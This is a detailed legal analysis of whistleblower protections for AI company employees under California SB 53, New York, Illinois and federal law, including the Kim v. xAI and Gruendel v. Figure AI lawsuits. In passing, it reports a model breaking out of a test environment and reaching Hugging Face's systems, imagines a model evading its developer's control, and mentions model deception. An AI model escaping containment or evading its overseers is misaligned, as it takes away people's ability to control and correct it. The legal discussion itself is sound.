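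The omission of California's Office of Emergency Services is stranger, because developers must report critical safety incidents to it. SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who warns the office of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee who tells the office that the company has failed to report an incident, because that employee is reporting a breach of law to a government agency.

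### Anonymous reports and the Attorney General's hotline

Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send a monthly update on its investigation to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief that a danger or violation exists, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, have their identity exposed, and then lose a retaliation claim because their grounds were too weak. It adds that companies can probably identify the senders of many reports, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

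SB 53 lets covered employees report outside the company through a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already had to run. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, the Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority for possible investigation, and officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

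SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Given that exemption and the hotline rule, LawAI overstates the problem when it writes that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. But the protection has gaps. The Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but that list doesn't include the employee's identity.

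From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Until then, the public has no official account of how many people have made these reports or what they reported.

It's also uncertain how well the Attorney General's office could judge a technical report. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert. They cite a survey of frontier company employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. That unanimity is a bad sign, even though people who answer a whistleblower charity's survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

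### Court orders under SB 53

A covered employee who sues can ask for a temporary order before trial, for example to stop or reverse a dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. It doesn't stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

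An early court order reinstating an employee could be worth more than the $10,000 penalty. Visa holders and employees close to a vesting date may need their jobs back within weeks, and a trial can take years. The Labor Code offers similar orders to anyone who sues under Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, not only to employees covered by SB 53. SB 53 also copies the general law's rules on burden of proof.

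A court may award attorney's fees to a worker who wins under SB 53. Luskin complains that the statute doesn't mention back pay, damages for distress or punitive damages, and expects lawsuits about which of them a worker can recover. But SB 53's remedies are in addition to those under other state laws, so a worker would usually be wise to add a claim under Section 1102.5 if the facts include a breach of law.

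### Three invented reports

Suppose a developer states publicly that its new model gave no useful help in tests on biological weapons. An engineer on the billing team sees internal results that show the opposite and tells the Attorney General. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 therefore protects her report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the statement was false, even though she isn't a covered employee. The company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but she can still have had reasonable cause for her report.

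In the second report, a covered employee whose company has broken no rule estimates that an AI model could help someone release a poison that would kill 30 people. LawAI reads the threshold as excluding even a risk of 49 deaths. That's right if nobody else would be hurt, but the threshold also counts serious injuries, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries, 55 people in all, would meet it.

His protection also depends on whether 30 deaths is an average or the worst case. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills 300 people, the average is 30 deaths, but the attack itself would far exceed the threshold. He may then be warning of a catastrophic risk, provided that a 10% chance is "material". If he means that the worst plausible attack would kill 30 people and injure nobody else, SB 53 doesn't protect him. He should explain the range of outcomes in his report, not just the average.

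In the third case, a contractor tests a model and warns that it has evaded the developer's control and could attack a power grid. The danger could well qualify as a catastrophic risk, but the statute protects only employees. LawAI suggests that a full-time, long-term contractor might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, and Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors.

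The Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower provisions, gives the argument some support. Under Section 2775, a worker normally counts as an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. A company that develops AI models might find it hard to show that testing them is outside its usual business. The rule has many exceptions, however, and someone employed by a separate evaluation firm would have a much weaker case against the developer. Contractors can still report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services as members of the public, but the right to report doesn't protect them from retaliation.

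### The dispute over warnings before harm

The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a disaster above the statutory threshold. A table in the article marks the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. LawAI, by contrast, considers the protection of catastrophic risk reports an important extension of California law because it covers warnings.

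LawAI is right on this point. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use the list of critical safety incidents to determine who is a covered employee. Under a separate provision, those employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. A risk, by definition, hasn't happened yet. The Public Press mistook the list of incidents, three of which involve actual harm, for a list of what employees may report. Luskin seems to make the same mistake when she objects that concerns shouldn't have to result in such dramatic events. Her list of incidents also omits the fourth type, deception by a model, which requires no injury.

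The Public Press also asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, whether it protected employees who reported concerns before harm occurred. He replied, "I think it would be before or after." His answer matches the enacted text, though the article presents it as a sign that he didn't know his own bill.

Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. This overstates the requirement, which is reasonable cause rather than proof, but it is hard to estimate the damage from a danger nobody has seen before. A cautious employee who can't tell whether a risk might kill 20 people or 200 may well keep quiet. An ordinary employee also has no protection for warning of a danger that breaks no law, even if it could kill thousands.

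The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 protected every employee of a covered developer, but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to the Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September restricted protection to safety staff. The final bill covers smaller disasters than the April version, but protects fewer of the employees who might warn of them.

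Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the restriction to the Public Press. He argued that if too many people were protected, a very large number might use the protections unfairly against companies. He also said the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and to avoid whistleblowers drawing them into public disputes.

The case for limiting protection to safety staff has some merit. They are better placed than a sales team to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, and a small office could waste a lot of time on poor reports. But the trade secrets argument doesn't justify the limit very well, because a confidential report from a billing engineer is no more likely to reach a rival than one from a safety researcher. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes careless claims, so protecting more employees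 who report to the same recipients would probably have placed little burden on the companies.

### Kim v. xAI

In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim filed a lawsuit that is one of the first big tests of California's general law against an AI developer. The account below consists of allegations from his lawyers' complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

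Kim joined xAI in April 2024. From December that year he complained that the company gave too few resources to safety, and in January 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly called AI safety "useless". Kim moved to the safety team full-time in July, after Grok praised Hitler in public posts. In August he sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated against some racial groups. On Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk on the project. The following Monday Ba dismissed him, shortly before he was due to present his work to the company's leaders.

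Kim also alleges that Ba kept changing his stated reasons for the dismissal. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, allegedly joined the dismissal meeting by phone and told Ba there was no basis for the dismissal.

Kim makes five claims against xAI and SpaceX. Two are for retaliation under Sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code, one is for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, and one is for unfair business practices. The fifth alleges that xAI broke an implied duty of good faith in his employment contract by dismissing him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He brings no claim under SB 53, because the Governor signed it two weeks after his dismissal and it didn't take effect until the following January.

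Kim's reports went to the right people, namely his supervisor, the head of legal, and Musk. The content of the reports may be a bigger problem. He says he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, and xAI could reply that he was predicting violations rather than reporting any.

Kim's lawyers say Grok's behaviour implicated several laws. One is a federal ban on teaching someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, knowing that they intend to use the information for a violent crime. A chatbot company will seldom know what a particular user intends. Another is a California provision on AI and discrimination, but the passage Kim quotes describes what "should" happen and reads more like a statement of policy than a rule. The consumer-protection theory looks more promising. Kim says he believed that xAI misled customers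 by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

Under SB 53, Kim would have had less need to tie his weapons warnings to a violation of law. From July 2025 he worked full-time on the safety team, and part of his job was to help collect data on catastrophic risks, so he would probably have been a covered employee. The statutory list of risks includes help with biological weapons. His reports of racial bias would still have needed protection under another law.

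xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Kim, who is now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, repeated his allegations to the New York City Council on 16 October. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that a SpaceX government-relations manager told the same hearing that she didn't know about his dismissal. Kang mentions no ruling in the lawsuit.

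### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. On 21 November 2025 he sued the company in a federal court in Northern California, alleging that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he had warned that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

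He sued Figure for whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination, according to the technology blogger Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. These reports describe the start of the case, before a court had tested either account.

SB 53 would probably not have helped Gruendel even if it had been in force. It covers companies that train very large general-purpose models, and a robot maker may never train one. An injury to one person by a robot would also fall far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

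In one respect, though, Gruendel may have an easier case than Kim. He alleges that the robots could seriously injure Figure's own employees, and California already has detailed workplace-safety law. Workers who report a dangerous machine can often point to a rule their employer has broken, which may be harder for workers who report a dangerous chatbot.

Figure's defence raises the question of why it dismissed Gruendel. If he shows that his warnings contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed him for his performance anyway. His performance reviews and the dates of any criticism will probably matter more than the robot's strength.

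### New York Labor Law 740

The Public Press reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI statute, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and that the state will use its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's existing law is Section 740 of the Labor Law, which the state broadened considerably in 2022. It protects a worker who reasonably believes either that the employer has broken a law or regulation, or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers current and former employees, as well as individual contractors who work for the employer's business and are not themselves employers. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

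Two of the hypothetical reports would therefore turn out differently in New York. The employee who feared 30 deaths would have a good claim, whether or not he worked on safety. The contractor who warned about a loss of control would probably have one too, as long as she worked for the developer as an individual. Someone who warned that AI in general might destroy humanity would have a weaker claim, because the danger must be specific and must come from the employer's conduct.

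Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. It defines public bodies to include Congress, state legislatures, elected local councils, courts and regulators, which avoids the doubt SB 53 leaves about members of Congress. The definition doesn't list the press. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, and cases in which the worker reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and won't correct it.

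A New York worker has two years to sue and may ask for a jury. A court can order reinstatement, back pay, front pay and attorney's fees. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly. New York workers may have a wider right to report than workers in California, but they may find retaliation harder to prove because New York doesn't have California's rule that an employer must justify itself by clear and convincing evidence.

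Which state's law applies normally depends on where a person works, even if the company's headquarters are elsewhere. An employee in San Francisco can't choose New York's law just because it is more generous. Remote workers and people who have moved between offices should check which state's law governs their employment before relying on either statute.

### Illinois

Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

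The general Illinois Whistleblower Act protects workers from retaliation independently of SB 315. The version that took effect in January 2025 covers employees in any industry who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. It protects reports to managers as well as to government agencies. A good-faith belief is easier to show than reasonable cause, because it depends more on the worker's honesty than on the evidence available at the time.

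SB 315 should widen what employees can report even under the general act. Once its duties take effect, failing to carry them out will breach state law, and an employee who notices a failure can report it without having to estimate how dangerous it is.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, with little effect so far on workers' rights to report. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order meant to stop each state from regulating AI in its own way. According to the Public Press, the order directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI rules and threatens to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that don't comply.

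An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override the statute by passing a law, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The Paypers described SB 53 as in force in November 2026 and reported that New York had opened registration for the developers the RAISE Act will cover.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a court strikes down one provision, the rest can survive, so a court could in theory remove the duty to publish safety frameworks and leave the protection for reports of catastrophic risk in place. Ordinary employees would then lose more than covered employees, because they are protected only when they report AI dangers that involve a violation of the law.

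The older statutes, Section 1102.5 in California and Section 740 in New York, are less exposed to federal preemption. They apply to restaurants and banks as much as to AI companies, so a federal law aimed at state AI regulation might well leave them in force. New York workers would keep their right to report a substantial and specific danger, which doesn't depend on the RAISE Act or any other AI law.

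## Federal bodies that can remedy retaliation

Congress has not yet written a whistleblower statute for AI. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists industries that have one, including nuclear energy since 1978, airlines since 2000 and Wall Street since 2010. An AI worker who wants federal help has to use a law Congress wrote for another purpose, such as preventing fraud on investors.

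Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen the incident and warned a government body. Protection would depend partly on facts that have little to do with the danger, such as whether the company was publicly traded or worked for the government.

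### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and OSHA

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Trevor Murray sued UBS, protects workers who report mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or breaches of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The worker must reasonably believe that one of these has occurred, and must report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Reports to a newspaper aren't protected. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to a reporter.

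The six subjects do not include danger, so an engineer who only warns her manager that a model could help someone make a nerve agent has not reported anything that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. If she adds that the company told investors its tests had ruled this out, when the tests found the opposite, she has probably reported securities fraud. An employee who honestly believes that the company has misled investors should therefore say so in the report. The false statement must also be one that would matter to an investor, and a general claim to take safety seriously is probably too vague.

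The claim starts at OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation under more than twenty federal statutes, many of them unrelated to workplace safety. The worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to file a complaint. Filing is free and needs no special form. OSHA checks that the complaint alleges the basic elements of a claim, asks the company to respond, and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. If so, it orders relief, which can include reinstating the worker while the case continues. Federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these early reinstatement orders.

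Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge. A worker who loses at OSHA and misses this deadline normally loses the claim for good. After the hearing, the case can go to the department's review board and then to a federal appeals court.

The worker can also start again in a federal trial court and ask for a jury if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint and the worker did not delay it in bad faith. Murray reached a jury this way. The department's decision is final only after the hearing and any appeal to the board, so the 180 days usually run out first.

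OSHA formally upholds few retaliation complaints, and far more end in a settlement. Workers fared especially badly in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites a 2010 complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those workers lost because their employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to such subsidiaries in 2010, so the figure is a poor guide to a worker's chances today.

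A worker who wins can be reinstated and recover back pay with interest, legal costs and, according to several federal appeals courts, damages for emotional distress. The act doesn't provide for double back pay or punitive damages.

OSHA also takes complaints from people who report hazards that endanger workers, as Robert Gruendel says he did at Figure AI. These complaints have a thirty-day deadline, and this route is much weaker because the worker cannot sue under the federal workplace-safety act if the Labor Department declines to take the employer to court.

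### The effect of a stock-market listing

Sarbanes-Oxley's retaliation section covers companies that have registered shares under the Securities Exchange Act, as every company listed on an American stock exchange must, and companies that have to file regular reports with the SEC. It also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's consolidated accounts.

The act began to cover employees of two large AI developers in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic went public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The act should also cover xAI's staff, since a parent company normally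 includes a business it owns in its consolidated accounts.

Anthropic's public filing in October probably did not by itself bring the company under the act. The duties that trigger coverage begin when a registration takes effect, shortly before trading starts. An employee whom Anthropic dismissed in early November might therefore have had no claim under the act, while a colleague dismissed three weeks later for making the same report could have had one.

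xAI dismissed Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing it, in September 2025, nine months before SpaceX listed, so Sarbanes-Oxley was little use to him. An xAI engineer dismissed today would still have to connect a safety warning to fraud. A belief like Kim's, that xAI misled customers about Grok, might be enough, because the victim of wire fraud doesn't have to be a shareholder. But courts disagree about whether the act protects reports of fraud unrelated to shareholders.

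A listing also increases the number of statements that can amount to securities fraud, because a listed company publishes a prospectus and then regular reports. An AI developer will probably discuss safety and security in them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff of publicly traded companies with AI products if what they report involves securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. But company lawyers usually fill prospectuses and regular reports with warnings about everything that might go wrong, and an employee will find it hard to argue that the company hid a danger its own prospectus mentions.

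The act can also protect people who work for a listed company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues point to *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court held that the act covered employees of a private firm that managed mutual funds for the public. The case is unrelated to the paint seller's case in California. An employee of an outside firm that tests a listed developer's models might rely on the same reasoning. Some lower courts have since read the decision narrowly, partly because mutual funds usually have no employees of their own who could report fraud.

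Employees who work abroad may also lack a claim, because federal appeals courts have refused to apply the retaliation section to them. This could exclude staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, even though Google's parent, Alphabet, is a public company.

### Dodd-Frank and the report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers a second claim for retaliation for reporting securities violations. Its terms are better in several ways, but fewer people qualify.

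Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He missed the 180-day deadline for an OSHA complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because he had not told the SEC. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, and the Court held that this definition applies to retaliation claims as well as to rewards.

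To qualify for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, SEC rules now require an employee to have reported to the agency in writing before the retaliation. Someone who complains to the general counsel on Monday, is fired on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday has no Dodd-Frank claim for the dismissal. If the same person writes to the SEC the Sunday before, the claim can succeed even if the company knew only about Monday's complaint. The Court accepted that the act protects someone who reports to both and suffers retaliation for the internal report. The rule gives employees a reason to go to the SEC first, although most companies would presumably rather hear about a problem before the government does.

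A worker who qualifies under Dodd-Frank can go straight to federal court. The deadline is six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. The act provides for reinstatement, legal costs and double back pay with interest. It would have doubled Murray's back pay award to about $1.3 million. Dodd-Frank doesn't list damages for distress, so a worker who also qualifies under Sarbanes-Oxley has a reason to use both acts. An arbitration agreement can keep a Dodd-Frank claim out of court, but not a Sarbanes-Oxley claim.

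Luskin describes Dodd-Frank as a possible route for AI employees when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company breaks securities law. The act may also protect employees of other private companies, because it forbids retaliation by any "employer" and the ban on securities fraud applies when a private company sells shares to investors. An employee of a private AI developer who believes the company lied to investors in a funding round could report this to the SEC and gain protection that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't offer.

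Neither act helps the employee in the Hugging Face example unless the company had deceived somebody about the risk.

### Employees of government contractors

Two contractor statutes come closer to protecting a pure safety warning. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code covers contractors for the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of Title 41 covers contractors for most other federal agencies. Both protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, the test that New York and Illinois also use. They also protect reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and breaches of law connected with a federal contract. Gitau and colleagues note that section 4712 extends to employees of subcontractors and grant recipients.

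Courts have interpreted the danger test mostly in cases about federal employees. In the case of Teresa Chambers, who lost her job as head of the US Park Police after warning about staff shortages, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. An AI employee who names a model, a release date and a test result has a much stronger case than one who warns that AI may eventually escape human control. With the escaped OpenAI model, a company could also argue that a break-in at another firm's servers threatens property, not public health or safety.

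The danger test in these statutes doesn't expressly require a link to the government contract. On a literal reading, an engineer at a defence contractor could rely on section 4701 after warning about the company's consumer chatbot. The company would probably reply that Congress meant to protect the government's own projects, so it would help the worker to show some connection with the contract.

The report can go to a member of Congress, an Inspector General (an agency's internal watchdog), a federal official who oversees the contract, or a law enforcement agency. It can also go to a manager or other employee whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct. A report to an ordinary colleague or the press doesn't count.

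If the company retaliates, the worker has three years to complain to the Inspector General of the agency that awarded the contract. The procedure then has several steps:

1. The Inspector General has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if the worker agrees to an extension.
2. The head of the agency has 30 days after receiving the report to order a remedy or refuse one. The order can include reinstatement, back pay and legal costs.
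3. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass after the complaint without an order, the worker has two years to sue in federal court and can ask for a jury. An extension of the investigation lengthens this wait.

The contributing-factor test applies, and the company can't use an arbitration agreement to block the claim. An Inspector General may decline to investigate a matter that the worker has already taken to another agency or court, so someone who has complained to California's Labor Commissioner should get advice before filing.

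In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These agreements may not all qualify under section 4701. The department described OpenAI's as an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside the normal rules for government purchases, and OpenAI could argue that it is not a contract under that section. Agreements can also end early. An employee can look up a company's current awards in USAspending, the government's public database, but may need a lawyer's advice on whether a particular award counts.

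National security work is the biggest exception. Neither statute protects a contractor's employee for disclosing information that relates to an intelligence agency's activities or that the employee discovered while working for one. Another statute forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' staff but doesn't let them sue. An engineer who helps an intelligence agency use a model may therefore have less protection than a colleague who sells the same model to the Department of Agriculture. The contractor statutes also don't authorise anyone to reveal classified information.

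### Group complaints and the National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This protection applies even if the employer has broken no other law. It can cover a single employee who speaks for colleagues or tries to organise them. Unlike the other federal routes, it can also cover statements to the press.

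This act is less likely to protect a warning about danger to the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. They were worried about the residents, and the Board held that their call was not a complaint about their own working conditions. By that reasoning, researchers who jointly write that a model endangers the public may have no protection. They have a better case if they also complain that the company overworks its testers or punishes those who report bad results.

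In *NLRB v. Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. AI workers who publicly criticise their company's model therefore have a stronger claim to protection if they explain how the criticism relates to their jobs.

The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 would have been a fairly good candidate for protection, because its signers acted together and asked for changes to confidentiality terms and reporting channels, which affect how employees work. If OpenAI had identified and dismissed the four signers who then worked there, they could have claimed that protection. Jacob Coxon's posts would be a weaker case, because he wrote alone and was leaving.

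The act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment in tasks such as hiring employees, disciplining them or assigning them work. Job titles don't determine who counts as a supervisor, and a researcher who leads a small team may not know whether the act covers her. The act also excludes executives who make company policy, so Ryan Beiermeister, who was a vice president at OpenAI, probably could not have used it.

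A worker has six months from the retaliation to file a charge with one of the Board's regional offices. If the staff find merit in the charge and the employer won't settle, the Board's general counsel prosecutes the case at public expense, which makes this route attractive to someone who can't afford a lawyer. But if the general counsel declines to prosecute, the worker can't take the claim to court. The usual remedy is reinstatement and back pay, minus whatever the worker has earned elsewhere. The Board can't award punitive damages or damages for distress.

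The Board needs a quorum of three members to decide cases, and it lacked one for almost all of 2025, after President Trump dismissed a member. The Senate confirmed two new members that December, bringing the total to three, but one member's term ran only until August 2026. Without a quorum, regional offices can still investigate and settle charges, but an employer that refuses to settle can appeal to a Board that is unable to rule. Before relying on this route, a worker can ask the regional office whether the Board currently has a quorum.

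SpaceX's history with the Board is discouraging. In 2022 the company dismissed a group of employees involved in an open letter that criticised Elon Musk's public behaviour. The Board's lawyers filed a complaint against SpaceX over eight of the dismissals in January 2024. SpaceX sued, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a pause in the Board's case while the company pursued that argument. In early 2026 the Board's staff dropped the case after another agency concluded that SpaceX came under the separate labour law for airlines and railways. It's unclear whether that conclusion extends to xAI's staff, who build chatbots.

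| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Contractor statutes | National Labor Relations Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fraud or breach of SEC rules | Breach of securities law | Contract abuses; substantial and specific danger | Working conditions, raised as a group |
| Who must receive the report | Federal agency, Congress or a suitable person inside the company | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | Listed federal officials, Congress or a suitable person inside the company | Colleagues, managers, agencies or the public |
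| First step | OSHA complaint | Federal lawsuit | Inspector General complaint | Charge at a regional office |
| Deadline for first step | 180 days | Usually six years | Three years | Six months |
| Own lawsuit | After 180 days without a final decision | Immediately | After refusal or, usually, 210 days | No |

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the first federal whistleblower bill written for AI on 15 May 2025. The bill, S. 1792, went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the same day. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists sponsors from both parties and announces a companion bill in the House. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still showed the committee referral as the Senate bill's last action.

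The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no minimum revenue or computing power, so a hospital that uses AI to read scans would come under it as well as a frontier developer. It would protect a report about any of these:

- a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
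- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief, and could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, supervisors or people inside the company with authority to act. Including national security and theft would help the employee in the Hugging Face example, who might struggle to show a danger to public health or safety.

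A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to federal court if the department issued no final decision within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill but propose many changes. They object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic. The first point is slightly overstated, since the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately.

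Another problem with the wording seems more serious. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, and the company dismisses her the next morning, it can argue that she had no failure to report because it had not yet had a chance to respond. The bill would then protect her second warning better than her first. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve this.

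They also point out that the bill leaves out breaches of state law, although the states have passed most of the AI rules. A Californian who reported a breach of SB 53 would still have to use Section 1102.5. The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so a researcher at an outside testing organisation would have no claim against the developer whose model she tested. Gitau and colleagues would cover such evaluators, whom SB 53 also leaves out, by extending protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

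Their other proposals address pressures specific to AI staff. They would add unvested equity to the remedies, forbid retaliation through a worker's visa, and presume that action against a worker within 90 days of a report is retaliation. They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Such a fine would deter retaliation far better than California's $10,000 penalty, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to oppose the bill. Luskin would extend protection to reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. She also notes that the bill offers no financial rewards.

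Before suing under S. 1792, a worker must complain to the Labor Department under the procedure of the airline whistleblower statute, which allows only 90 days. The bill's time limit of up to six years or more, which Gitau and colleagues count among its strengths, applies only to the lawsuit. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same complaint procedure but sets its own 180-day deadline. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline to S. 1792, a worker who waits four months to complain could lose the claim.

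### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

The proposal's best chance in 2026 was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Grassley and Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment in June, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Submitting an amendment doesn't add it to the bill. Senators submitted dozens of amendments to the same bill on 24 June alone, and the Senate set each aside for possible later consideration (Congressional Record, 2026).

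In July, the Senate failed to advance the defence bill in a procedural vote of 50 to 46, as Democrats objected to the war with Iran, an issue unrelated to the amendment (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)). The House passed its own version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. The House released a text the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. Neither was law then. The amendment can protect workers only if Congress includes it in the final version and the bill is enacted.

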